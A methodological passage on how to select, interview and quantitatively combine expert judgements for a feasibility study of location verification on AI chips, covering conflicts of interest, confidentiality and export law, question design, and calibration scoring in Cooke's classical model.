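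Social scientists often set the number of interviews by saturation, the point at which further interviews yield little or nothing new. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) reviews the evidence, including an analysis of 60 interviews in which researchers found 70% of all themes in the first six and 92% in the first 12. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* notes that those interviewees were fairly alike, and that a study across several sites and cultures needed 20 to 40 interviews.

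Saturation works well for opinions that many people share, such as operators' worries about customer privacy. Six interviews have a better than 99% chance of turning up a view that 55% of people hold, but only a 74% chance of turning up a flaw that one engineer in five knows about. One common rule is to analyse ten interviews and stop when three more produce nothing new, but any three independent interviews would miss that flaw 51% of the time. An analyst can therefore report that operators' objections reached saturation, but an engineer may still know of an undisclosed attack.

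Guest and colleagues offer a simple way to report when further interviews stop adding much new information. The analyst counts the themes in the first few interviews, then the new themes in the next two or three. If five interviews produced 40 themes and the next three added two, the new information is 5%, the looser of their two thresholds for stopping. Readers can judge that figure much better than a bare statement that the study "reached saturation".

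Forecasts need a different calculation, because the aim is to average several judgements and not to find one person who knows. Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues, in *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*, report that extra experts add little after as few as three or four, since informed people draw on the same limited knowledge. If the experts' errors each have a standard deviation of σ and any two have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of their average is

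σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

If the correlation between experts' errors (ρ) is 0.5, the average of four experts' estimates has a standard error of 0.79σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single expert's error. With ten experts it is 0.74σ, so six more interviews reduce the error only slightly. With four experts from more varied backgrounds, whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2, it is 0.63σ. Verdolini and colleagues accordingly prioritize the diversity of experts over how many there are.

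### Evidence that the choice changes the answer

The best measurements of this effect come from energy research, where several groups have asked experts from different sectors to forecast the cost of the same technology. *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three such studies, which surveyed 67 American and European experts. Each expert gave a low, middle and high estimate of the cost of building a nuclear reactor in 2030. The paper compared the middle estimates, allowing for reactor type, the level of public research funding and the expert's region.

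Government experts expected costs about 14% higher than academics did, and industry experts about 31% higher. Those percentages are approximations because the analysis used logarithms, and the exact industry gap is nearer 37%. Anadón and colleagues suggest that people in industry think more about labour, materials, licensing and permits, which academics can more easily overlook. Americans expected costs about 22% lower than Europeans did.

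A firmware update has its own equivalents of permits, such as testing on every server model and agreeing a release date with customers. Professors might well leave these out of an estimate. But the study shows only that the groups disagreed, not who was right about 2030, and industry experts may have had reasons of their own to expect high costs.

The gap also disappears for some technologies. *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design and R&D assumptions* pooled estimates from 65 experts in five studies of solar power and found that neither employer nor nationality affected the central estimates. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*, extended the comparison to 16 studies, 169 experts and five technologies. Academics' best-case estimates were more optimistic than industry's for nuclear power and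 carbon capture, but more pessimistic for biofuels. One explanation they offer is that companies in Europe and America had recently built far more solar plants than nuclear ones, so solar experts in every sector had similar evidence.

If that explanation is right, the choice of experts matters most for technologies that nobody has yet deployed at scale, such as mandatory chip tracking. But an analyst can't correct for the problem by adding 31% to the professors' estimates, because the size and direction of the gap vary too much between technologies.

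Experts from different sectors may also differ in how sure they are. Nemet and colleagues divided the range between each expert's high and low estimates by the middle estimate, and found that academics' ranges were about 12% wider than those of people in industry. This result is less well established than the cost gap, because the same paper describes nuclear academics as less uncertain than those in industry, and Anadón and colleagues had found no difference between the groups.

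Nemet and colleagues conclude that researchers should use a mixed pool of experts, because they cannot know in advance whether the mix will matter. Among the energy studies that Verdolini and colleagues reviewed, only just over half had at least one expert from each of academia, government and the private sector, and five had nobody from industry. The number of experts per study ranged from three to 163.

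### Experts with something to gain

Nvidia's employees and shareholders have the most obvious interest in a study of chip tracking, but companies that provide location verification have an opposing one. Transformer reports that companies already use delay-based location verification commercially. Engineers who run such services may know how often a machine in the right place fails a check, which would be valuable to a study. But their employers could win large contracts if Congress made location checks compulsory. A professor who advises one of these companies or owns shares in it has the same interest, despite working at a university.

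Some interests are not financial. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, calls location verification "proven technology" and says it can work at scale. Its staff may sincerely believe this, but a finding of infeasibility would damage their campaign. Similarly, researchers who hope for another grant know that a foundation that supports a policy and funds a study of its feasibility will probably prefer to hear that the policy is feasible.

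It is better to include experts who have an interest in the outcome, and limit the damage their interests can do, than to exclude them. Excluding them would remove most of the people who know how the chips work, including every engineer at Nvidia. It would also favour academics, who expected the lowest costs in the nuclear studies.

Experts should provide a short written declaration of interests before the interview. It should cover their employers now and over the past five years, shares and options, consulting work, stakes in companies that sell verification tools, research funding and public statements on the policy. "Independent consultant" does not adequately describe someone who earns half their income from a chip maker. If an expert must stay anonymous, the study can still report the type of interest.

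Experts with a stake in the outcome are most useful on questions of fact, where a document or a test can expose a false answer. If an Nvidia engineer says that Hopper lacks a hardware feature, the analyst can check. The same engineer's forecast that an update would take 18 months is much harder to check, so the analyst should also ask people with opposing interests. Similar estimates given independently by an Nvidia engineer and a start-up's engineer are much stronger evidence than two similar estimates from Nvidia.

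When company engineers and outside experts disagree, the study should report their estimates separately. Suppose that three Nvidia engineers estimate 12, 14 and 18 months for the firmware, while three outsiders estimate three, four and six. The median of all six is nine months, which none of them would defend. If the study instead reports medians of 14 and four months, a legislator can see that the answer depends on whom the analyst asked. The analyst also has a reason to go back and find out whether the outsiders forgot about testing or the Nvidia engineers assumed a small team.

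Experts with a stake can correct factual errors in a draft, but they shouldn't write its conclusions, and a funder shouldn't pick the interviewees. The analysts should fill in the same declaration as the experts. IAPS, for example, had already published a study of delay-based verification before it interviewed the seven professors, and its brief was intended to build on that work. Such an organisation would benefit from letting someone who had no part in the earlier study choose some of the interviewees.

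## Conducting interviews and workshops under confidentiality

An engineer may offer only an hour for an interview, so the analyst should read the public documents first and ask only what they leave open. A one-page brief can give the known facts with their sources, the missing fact and why it matters. If the missing fact is how long an H100 takes to sign a reply, the brief would explain how an error in that time changes the distance limit. Sending the brief in advance lets the engineer check with their employer's lawyer what they may discuss. The brief should leave out published estimates of anything the engineer will be estimating, because those would bias the engineer's answer towards them.

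The analyst should get written consent from each engineer. The consent form should state who is paying for the study, who will see the notes, how the study may use the answers, and that the engineer can skip any question and withdraw before a stated date. It should also include a question about whether the employer knows about the interview. If the company arranges the interview, the engineer runs less risk, but a press officer may sit in and the answers may be closer to the company's official position. An engineer who talks privately may be franker but could lose their job, and the analyst shouldn't press anyone to take that risk.

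### Terms of attribution

Journalists use shorthand terms for what they may publish and how they may describe the source. Oxford University Press lists four levels in material for a reporting textbook, and policy researchers often use a fifth arrangement, the Chatham House Rule. The table gives the usual meaning of each.

| Terms | What the study may publish | What a later reader can check |
|---|---|---|
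| On the record | The speaker's words, name and job | The speaker's experience and interests, and the claim itself by asking them |
| On background | The speaker's words, with an agreed description such as "a former firmware engineer at a chip maker" | Whether that kind of person would know |
| Deep background | The information, with no description of the source | Only whether other evidence agrees |
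| Chatham House Rule | The information, without the identity or affiliation of anyone present | Only whether other evidence agrees |
| Off the record | Nothing | Nothing |

The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* warns that even experienced journalists disagree about what some of these labels mean, and recommends plain language instead. An analyst could write: "We may quote this sentence and call you a former Nvidia firmware engineer. We will not give your name or the years you worked there."

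Under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London policy institute where it originated, participants may use what they hear, but "neither the identity nor the affiliation" of any speaker or other participant may be revealed. An organiser who publishes the guest list therefore breaks the Rule, unless the guests have agreed to an exception. Withholding affiliations is a problem for a study of chip tracking, because readers will want to know whether the person who called it impractical works for Nvidia. Organisers can ask participants in advance for permission to label each remark by sector and financial interest.

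The Rule also protects the speaker but not the information. If an Nvidia engineer describes the company's key storage in front of an AMD engineer, the Rule allows the AMD engineer to use that information. So a meeting that will cover secrets needs a confidentiality agreement.

Interviewers should start on the record and negotiate exceptions for particular statements. An engineer may agree to be named when describing how the industry tests firmware, but want anonymity when criticising a former employer's schedule. The news agency AP allows anonymous material only if it is information rather than opinion or speculation, is vital to the story, is unavailable on other terms and comes from someone in a position to know. AP also routinely looks for a second independent source, and describes the first source's motive where relevant. A feasibility study needs forecasts, so it can't follow AP's ban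 on anonymous opinion. Because readers can't look up an anonymous forecaster's record, the study should print the assumptions and reasoning behind the forecast.

### What an engineer may lawfully say

Three sets of limits apply to what an engineer in the United States can disclose, and an analyst who is unsure about any of them should ask a lawyer. The strictest is usually the engineer's confidentiality agreement. It is a contract, so it can cover information that is not a trade secret, although most agreements exclude what is already public. The analyst should ask the engineer to reread this agreement, and any that covers a supplier's components, before the interview.

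Trade-secret law applies even without a contract. Under the U.S. Code (2021), technical information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court that covers California, where Nvidia has its headquarters. Under its model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, facts that an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, but the skills an employee develops at work are not. An engineer can therefore use their experience to estimate how long firmware for a complicated chip usually takes, but how long Hopper's firmware took is a fact about Nvidia that may be a trade secret.

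Public facts are not always safe to share, because a novel combination of them can be a trade secret. For example, an engineer who explains which six published techniques Nvidia combines to protect its keys could be revealing a trade secret.

An interviewer can also break the law. A LexisNexis guide to the federal statute explains that the "improper means" of acquiring a secret include inducing someone to breach a duty of secrecy. The statute does not treat reverse engineering as improper, so timing a rented chip, if the rental contract allows it, is much safer than persuading an engineer to reveal the result. PolicyRisk describes the statute's whistleblower immunity as covering confidential disclosures made to a government official or an attorney solely to report a suspected violation of the law. That immunity does not cover an engineer who tells a think tank that chip tracking would be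 easy.

Sharing technical information in conversation can count as an export under US rules. DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's technology-security agency, defines "technology" to include the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, even if it is only spoken. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the export rules, treats telling a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in California who explains an unpublished design to a Chinese citizen at a Washington think tank may therefore have exported it to China. Whether that needs a licence depends on the technology and the country. In 2024 BIS added a limited number of requirements for such conversations, some of which cover developing or producing integrated circuits.

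These rules do not apply to published information, the contents of published patents or non-proprietary descriptions of a system. A talk at a conference open to the interested public can count as publication, but a talk at an invitation-only workshop does not. The rules also exempt the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, but this exemption does not cover controlled technology that a company releases to researchers for the work. A think tank's plan to publish a report therefore does not protect an engineer who gives it a confidential briefing.

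### Questions that do not ask for secrets

An analyst can learn a lot by asking interviewees for their professional knowledge of general design practice rather than for secrets. For example, instead of asking how Nvidia stores the H100's identity key, the analyst can ask how a competent team would normally store an identity key in a data-centre chip and what teams tend to get wrong. The answer doesn't prove what Nvidia did, but it gives the analyst a sensible starting assumption and a list of weaknesses to look for in public documents.

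Analysts often need only an order of magnitude. If a chip takes 0.1 ms to sign a reply, ignoring the delay adds 10 km to the fibre limit, while ignoring a 10 ms delay adds 1,000 km. An engineer who says competent designs are "nearer 1 ms than 10" tells the analyst whether the problem is serious. The analyst should ask about chips of that type in general, since even a rough figure for a particular product may be confidential.

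Engineers also like correcting mistakes, so the analyst can hand over a page of published claims and ask which one the engineer would be most embarrassed to see in a report to Congress. For chip tracking, the page might include the estimate that firmware development would cost less than $1 million and the claim that signing certificates sit in "on-chip Trusted Platform Modules". A correction can reveal a secret, so the engineer should be free to say only that something on the page is wrong. The analyst mustn't treat claims the engineer didn't correct as confirmed, because the engineer may know nothing about them or may not be allowed to discuss them.

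The most valuable answer is often a reference to a manual, a patent or a conference talk, which the study can cite instead of the engineer's word. When no such document exists, the analyst can ask what test an outside laboratory should run to check the claim.

### How wording changes the answer

Experts asked "Is location verification feasible?" can each interpret the question differently. An engineer could truthfully answer yes when thinking of new Blackwell chips and a careless reseller, or no when thinking of H100s already in data centres, a foreign intelligence service and a 180-day deadline.

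A better question fixes those conditions:

*By December 2027, could Nvidia release firmware that lets H100s already in data centres sign a landmark's challenge, so that an owner with $1 million and six months could not fake the reply, and no more than one correctly placed chip in 1,000 fails on an ordinary day?*

The chip generation determines whether the work is a software update or a new design. The attacker's budget and time determine how strong the key protection must be, and the deadline rules out changes that would need new hardware. The failure rate determines whether anyone could use the results. An operator with 100,000 chips would get 1,000 false alarms a day at a daily failure rate of 1%, and 100 at 0.1%.

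No one person can answer the whole question. The firmware engineer can answer the part about the deadline, a security practitioner the part about the attacker, and a cloud operator the part about failures. The analyst should ask each to assume that the other conditions hold.

Smaller changes in wording also matter. "Could Nvidia do this?" is a question about engineering, but "Would Nvidia do this?" also involves money and politics. "Isn't 180 days unrealistic?" invites the expert to agree. The analyst can ask how many months the work would take a full-time team, and then how many with normal staffing. The difference shows how much of a long forecast is due to priorities.

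### Two sample interviews

For a firmware engineer, the analyst might ask:

1. Which chip generations and which parts of the firmware have you worked on, and what can't you discuss?
2. What normally has to happen between finishing a firmware change for a data-centre chip and releasing it to customers?
3. Which of those steps takes longest, and does it take days, weeks or months?
4. Suppose that H100s in data centres had to sign a landmark's challenge by December 2027. What would be most likely to prevent it?
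5. How many months would the work take a full-time team, and how many with normal staffing?
6. Published estimates for tracking of this kind include one year and two to four years. Which is further from yours, and what might its authors have overlooked?
7. What public document or outside test would show whether you are right?

The analyst shares the published estimates only after the engineer has given one, so that they can't influence the engineer's answer. If the interview has to be cut short, the analyst should keep the second question, because the answer is a list of tasks that other firmware engineers can check.

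For a network manager at a cloud operator, the questions are mostly about ordinary days:

1. In the industry generally, what share of AI servers have no outside network connection: almost none, a tenth, half or most?
2. Out of 10,000 legally held chips, how many would fail to answer a message on an ordinary day: one, ten, 100 or 1,000?
3. What are the usual reasons, and how long does each last?
4. Who would have to approve a firewall change that let landmarks reach the chips, and how long does approval usually take?
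5. If a regulator asked about a silent chip, what could you show them without identifying the customer?
6. Which part of the current proposals would cause most trouble in a real data centre?

The manager can answer the second question to the nearest power of ten without disclosing how many chips the company owns. The answer to the third helps a regulator decide how long a chip can be out of contact before anyone investigates.

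### Notes and the interviewee's check

Ideally one person asks the questions and another takes notes. NewsLab, a training site for journalists, advises marking notes with the terms on which the source gave each piece of information, since a reporter who forgets them can accidentally break a promise. The note-taker should also mark each statement as a fact, a forecast or an official position, and as an exact quote or a paraphrase. Names belong in a separate encrypted file. If the interviewee lets slip something that sounds like a secret, the note-taker should stop writing and the analyst should consult a lawyer before using it.

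Automatic transcription needs particular care because sending a recording of controlled technology to a server abroad can count as an export. BIS exempts unclassified files with end-to-end encryption if the encryption and the country of storage meet certain conditions, but a transcription service usually has to decrypt the audio to process it.

Within a few days, the analyst should send the interviewee the exact statements that the study may use, with the proposed description of the source. The interviewee can correct errors, add missing conditions and point out confidential material, but can't rewrite the study's conclusions. The analyst should keep both versions of any changed statement. If "eight months" becomes "at least 18 months" after the company's lawyers review the statement, the analyst should ask what new fact explains the change.

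### Interviews, workshops and working groups

Private interviews work well for facts that people won't discuss in front of competitors, and they keep one person's estimate from influencing another's. But an academic who misunderstands how a chip starts up may never meet the engineer who could correct them, so the analyst has to raise objections from one interview in others without revealing who made them.

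Experts in a workshop can correct each other directly. At RAND's 2024 workshop on hardware-enabled mechanisms, participants from industry, government and civil society assessed four options. With a fixed list, everyone judges the same proposals, and an organiser can collect written assessments before the discussion and report them by sector. O'Gara and colleagues, whose report also came out of a workshop, covered what was known about each mechanism's feasibility, how an adversary might attack it, and the open research questions. This is a good agenda because even a mechanism's supporters have to discuss attacks.

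Some workshops are closer to public meetings. The National Academies' *Enabling a Resilient U.S. Microelectronics Ecosystem* (2024) summarises a one-day workshop of panels with government and private stakeholders. Panels are good for comparing positions, but an engineer is unlikely to describe an unfixed flaw in public.

Members of a standing working group meet repeatedly, so they have time to build trust and can respond quickly to events. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a Californian think tank, runs one on chip exports. The group is part of an initiative that IST began in May 2025, with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, to strengthen enforcement of the export controls (*IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy*, 2025). People who think the controls are a mistake may be less inclined to join such a group.

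In January 2026 the US government began reviewing licence applications for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The next month IST published the group's views in a memo, *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026). Members thought that location verification could help regulators decide which chips to investigate, although it would not stop all smuggling. They described early prototypes as "coarse but useful", with a precision of a few hundred miles. Several thought the precision could improve quickly if big vendors put modest effort into R&D.

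Tang and Tran do not give the members' names or employers, or say how many there were. Readers can still check one of the group's arguments for themselves. Several members pointed out that if someone could split a large computing job across about ten clusters, a regulator would have to set the monitoring threshold about ten times lower to catch it. The figure of a few hundred miles is harder to check because it depends on which prototypes the members had seen and how far away the landmarks were, which made a large difference in Alpay and Alpay's trials. The forecast of quick improvement is weaker still, since "quickly" and "modest" are so vague.

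### How groups go wrong

In a group discussion, junior engineers may defer to a vice-president or a famous cryptographer, even if they are the only people present who have written firmware recently. The chair can ask for written answers before anyone speaks, then invite the most junior people to talk first.

The first number mentioned can also anchor the rest. Suppose three engineers would privately estimate six, eight and ten months for a firmware update. If a senior colleague opens with 24, they might say 12, 15 and 18 instead. The group would then seem closer to agreement than it is, and the median of all four estimates would rise from nine months to 16.5. Collecting estimates privately before the discussion prevents this, and formal methods of expert elicitation build on the same idea.

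Participants' silence in front of competitors is harder to fix. A cloud operator won't admit to frequent outages in front of rivals and potential customers, and company lawyers may forbid any talk of future products. If nobody objects when the chair asks for disagreement, that is therefore only weak evidence that they agree. Organisers can hold separate sessions for each company, or call every participant within a few days to ask what they chose not to say.

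Anonymous claims from a meeting cause trouble when later reports repeat them as fact. Tang and Tran write that members discussing stricter rules for cloud access to the most advanced chips generally considered one approach "quite doable" in principle for data centres overseas. A careless author could easily quote the phrase as support for chip tracking. Similarly, "a few hundred miles" could become "location verification is accurate to a few hundred miles" in a second report and "studies have found" in a third. A reader would then count three sources for a figure that came from one discussion.

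RTDNA's *Using Confidential Sources* advises broadcast journalists to attribute another outlet's anonymous information to that outlet and describe its sources as clearly as possible. Anyone who reuses the figure should therefore say that unnamed members of IST's working group gave it in early 2026, and should count it as one source no matter how many reports repeat it.

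## Turning expert judgements into numbers

A legislator who reads that location checks are "likely" to work can't tell whether the expert meant 55% or 95%. The difference grows when several things must go right. Suppose a check needs firmware that arrives on time, a key that thieves can't extract, enough landmarks, and firewalls that let the pings through, and an engineer calls each one "likely". If the four are independent, the chance that all of them happen is 66% when "likely" means 90%, but 13% when it means 60%.

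Judgements about security have the same problem. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of how to protect AI models from theft, gave an example in Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). In his example, 50 employees can read a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and the chief executive is 98% sure that any given one of them won't leak the weights. Most people would call such staff trustworthy, but the chance that none of them leaks the weights is only about 36% (0.98^50).

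"Hard" is no clearer, because it can mean slow, expensive or beyond what anyone knows how to do.

### Asking for three values

Analysts usually ask each expert for three estimates of a quantity that somebody could later measure, such as how many months Nvidia would take, after assigning a full-time team, to release firmware that lets H100s sign a landmark's challenge. The estimates are called the 5%, 50% and 95% values, and each percentage is the chance, in the expert's judgement, that the true number is lower than that estimate.

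It is best to ask for the low and high ends of the 90% range first, since people who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The analyst can then check the range by asking which of two imaginary bets the expert prefers. One pays $100 if the true answer falls inside the range, and the other pays $100 if the expert draws a winning ticket from a bag in which 90 of 100 tickets win. An expert who prefers the bag is less than 90% sure of the range and should widen it.

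Suppose an engineer answers four, nine and 24 months. The analyst can use these answers to estimate the chance of meeting the 180-day deadline in the first draft of the Chip Security Act, even though the engineer wasn't asked about that deadline. If the 45% probability between four and nine months is spread evenly, two-fifths of it, or 18%, falls before six months. Adding the 5% probability below four months gives a 23% chance of meeting the deadline.

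The analyst should also ask why the engineer chose each outer value. If the engineer chose 24 months because the signing code might need a redesign, other engineers can say how often that happens.

### Four procedures

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists its core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. For the firmware question, a facilitator would privately collect values and reasons from each engineer, send everyone an anonymous summary, and ask for revised answers, repeating this until the answers stop changing much. Because the answers are anonymous, nobody can defer to the famous cryptographer's. But some people will move towards the middle simply because it is the middle, so a narrower spread in the second round doesn't prove the group has become more accurate.

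The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a group discussion. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), each expert first studies the background material and gives an estimate with written reasons. The facilitator collates the estimates and steers the discussion towards the disagreements. Experts then make a second estimate, which need not differ from their first or match anyone else's, and the analyst combines the results mathematically.

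In the IDEA protocol, each expert gives four numbers: the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The analyst then converts every range to the same confidence level. If an engineer says 4 to 12 months, with a best guess of 6 and 60% confidence, a common way to get a 90% range is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 3 to 15 months.

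The Sheffield framework, SHELF, is a method for getting a single answer from a group. Experts first judge alone, and the facilitator shows the group each person's answer as a probability curve. The experts discuss their differences, then agree on a curve that represents what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. This suits questions where each expert knows a different part of the answer, such as how long a firmware update would take to write, test and install. But it depends heavily on a facilitator who can stop a senior person from dominating.

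In Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, experts give 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates for the study's questions and for seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. The analyst scores each expert on the seed questions and gives higher-scoring experts more weight in the combined answer. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) lists a 2012 study of information security risks among the publications on the method.

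Any procedure that ends by combining answers mathematically can go wrong at that step. Suppose an outsider's 90% range for finishing the firmware is three to five months and an Nvidia engineer's is 14 to 20. Averaging the ends gives 8.5 to 12.5 months, a narrow range that both experts think very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities is better. If the outsider gives a 97% chance of finishing within six months and the engineer gives 1%, the average is 49%, which correctly shows that the panel does not know whether Nvidia could meet the deadline.

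In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) call averaging the ends of experts' ranges "a very common and rather severe mistake". In one example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of American ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The average of their medians was 533, but the true answer was 200. When the analysts instead averaged the experts' whole distributions, the median of the result was close to 200.

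### A calibration score worked through

An expert's three values divide the possible answers to a question into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers to many questions will fall into those intervals in shares of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions:

| | Below the 5% value | Between 5% and 50% | Between 50% and 95% | Above the 95% value |
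|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Expert B | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Seven of the ten true answers fell outside Expert B's ranges, which should have missed about one. Cooke's score measures how surprising such a result would be if the expert were well calibrated. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the statistic as

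2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of seed questions, s the share of true answers that fell in an interval, p the expected share and ln the natural logarithm. The sum runs over the four intervals, and an empty interval adds nothing.

For Expert A, the terms 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05), 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) and 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45) sum to 0.0693 − 0.0471 + 0.0527 = 0.0749. Multiplying the sum by 20 gives a statistic of about 1.5. For Expert B, the sum is 0.8318 − 0.1622 − 0.1504 + 0.5375 = 1.0567, and the statistic is about 21.1.

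The analyst then looks up each statistic in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of intervals. The result is the expert's calibration score, the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It is 0.68 for Expert A and 0.0001 for Expert B.

Scoring calibration alone would reward uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The information score for one question is Σ p ln(p/r), where p is the probability assigned to each interval and r is the interval's share of the whole scale. On a scale of 0 to 20 months, values of 4, 8 and 16 months score 0.28, while values of 7, 8 and 9 months score 1.76.

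If those were typical of A and B, A's weight would be 0.68 × 0.28, or about 0.19, and B's would be about 0.00017, giving A 99.9% of the total. B's narrow ranges make its information score about six times A's, but A's calibration score is nearly 7,000 times B's. The method also drops experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off, so B would probably get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined answer its best score on the seed questions.

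The combined estimate from this panel is therefore just Expert A's estimate, which is a common result. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies, and in 12 of them the best-scoring weighted combination gave all the weight to one expert. In a study of chip tracking, that expert might work for Nvidia. Seed questions test skill, not honesty, so an engineer who answers them truthfully could still exaggerate how long it would take to meet a mandate. A study that uses the method should publish each expert's weight next to their interests.

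### Why ten questions are few

If one more true answer had fallen below A's 5% value instead of in the third interval, A's score would have dropped from 0.68 to 0.30, and A's weight would have more than halved.

An overconfident expert can also pass a calibration test by luck. Suppose an engineer's 90% ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time. If the analyst accepts anyone whose ranges miss the true value on at most two of ten questions, this engineer has a 38% chance of passing, while a well-calibrated one has a 7% chance of failing. With 20 questions and a limit of four misses, these chances fall to 24% and 4%.

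Adding questions helps less if their answers are correlated. If an expert is asked for the release dates of ten Nvidia firmware updates, one unforeseen staff shortage could delay them all, and the expert would seem to have made ten mistakes. In Calleo's simulations of related seed questions, the usual score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. Calleo also estimated that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three social-science studies were only as informative as 11 to 13 independent ones. Analysts should therefore take their questions from several companies, products and years.

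*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) points out that asking more seed questions takes up more of the experts' time. An engineer who has offered an hour might spend half of it on ten seed questions.

### Seed questions for chips and security

Seed questions should come from the experts' own field. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment by Cooke and Goossens in which teachers at a technical college did significantly better than their students on technical questions but not on general knowledge. General-knowledge questions would therefore be a poor test of who understands firmware.

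The ideal question, according to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, is one whose answer nobody knows when the experts respond but which becomes known afterwards. The analyst can create some of these by arranging a test. The following would suit a study of chip tracking or model theft:

| Expert | Seed question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chip engineer | What is the shortest time, in milliseconds, that a rented H100 will take to sign a message in 5,000 attempts next month? | A laboratory test |
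| Chip engineer | How many firmware flaws will a named chip maker disclose in the next three months? | Its security bulletins |
| Chip engineer | For a named flaw from 2023, how many days passed between the researchers' report and the fixed firmware? | The researchers' published timeline |
| Security practitioner | How many hours will hired testers need to gain administrator access at a company that has agreed to a test? | The testers' log |
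| Security practitioner | What percentage of 1,000 employees will enter a password on a fake login page in next month's exercise? | The company that runs the exercise |
| Security practitioner | How many attempts will a laboratory need to bypass the start-up checks on a named older chip? | The laboratory's report |

Historical questions are easier to find. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* used past price changes as seed questions and future ones as the real questions. An analyst could do the same with past and future firmware releases, provided the experts don't remember the dates or look them up.

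The answers to the best seed questions about chips are as secret as the facts the study lacks. "How many months did Hopper's attestation firmware take?" would be a good test of someone forecasting a location update, but an outside analyst doesn't know the answer. Nvidia's own engineers might know it exactly, in which case the question would measure their access to the facts rather than their calibration.

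Scoring experts against public answers also skews the results. A practitioner could be well calibrated on disclosed break-ins by criminals but badly wrong about intelligence services, whose successes rarely become public. A company could partly solve this by giving a few answers in confidence to a neutral scorer, who would publish only the experts' scores.

### How accurate elicited numbers have been

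Experts' ranges are usually too narrow. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Within a panel, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst's.

To test whether weighting experts by score helps, researchers set the weights with some of the seed questions and test the combined answer on the others. With ten seed questions, they might set the weights with eight and test on two, repeating this for all 45 ways to choose the two. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this strong would be about 0.001. Cooke and colleagues extended the comparison to 49 studies, including those 33, with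 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and found that performance weights did better in 42 of them.

The advantage of performance weights came from narrower ranges, not better calibration. In those tests, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, where perfect calibration would average 0.5. According to Colson and Cooke, performance weighting roughly doubled the information score once at least half of the seed questions were used to set the weights. Doubling that score roughly equals halving the width of a 90% range.

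Other researchers got weaker results. Robert Clemen was the first to question whether the method worked on questions that hadn't been used to set the weights. He found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but not when they extended the comparison to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that both teams removed one question at a time, a method biased against performance weights, and that some of Lin and Cheng's figures don't match those from the standard software.

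The reply is reasonable, but Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both favourable comparisons. His data are public, so others can check them. More fundamentally, these tests compare answers to one set of seed questions with answers to another. They rarely show whether the experts were right about the study's own questions, because usually nobody ever learns the answers.

Analysts who can't find good seed questions can still improve on the simple average of experts' 50% values, which is what most people use. Cooke and colleagues found that this average's typical error was 1.46 times that of the middle value of an equally weighted combination of experts' whole distributions, and 1.65 times that of a performance-weighted one. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them properly. Averages of single best guesses can be very unreliable, because experts occasionally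 make errors so large that adding more experts may not stabilise the average (Cooke 2026, *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*).

#### Energy forecasts and what happened

Energy costs are one of the few areas where researchers have compared elicited forecasts of technology with outcomes. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares experts' forecasts of 2019 costs for six technologies with forecasts from four simple statistical models. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the technologies as nuclear power, solar modules, onshore and offshore wind, and two kinds of hydrogen electrolyser. The models assumed that costs would keep falling with time or with the amount installed.

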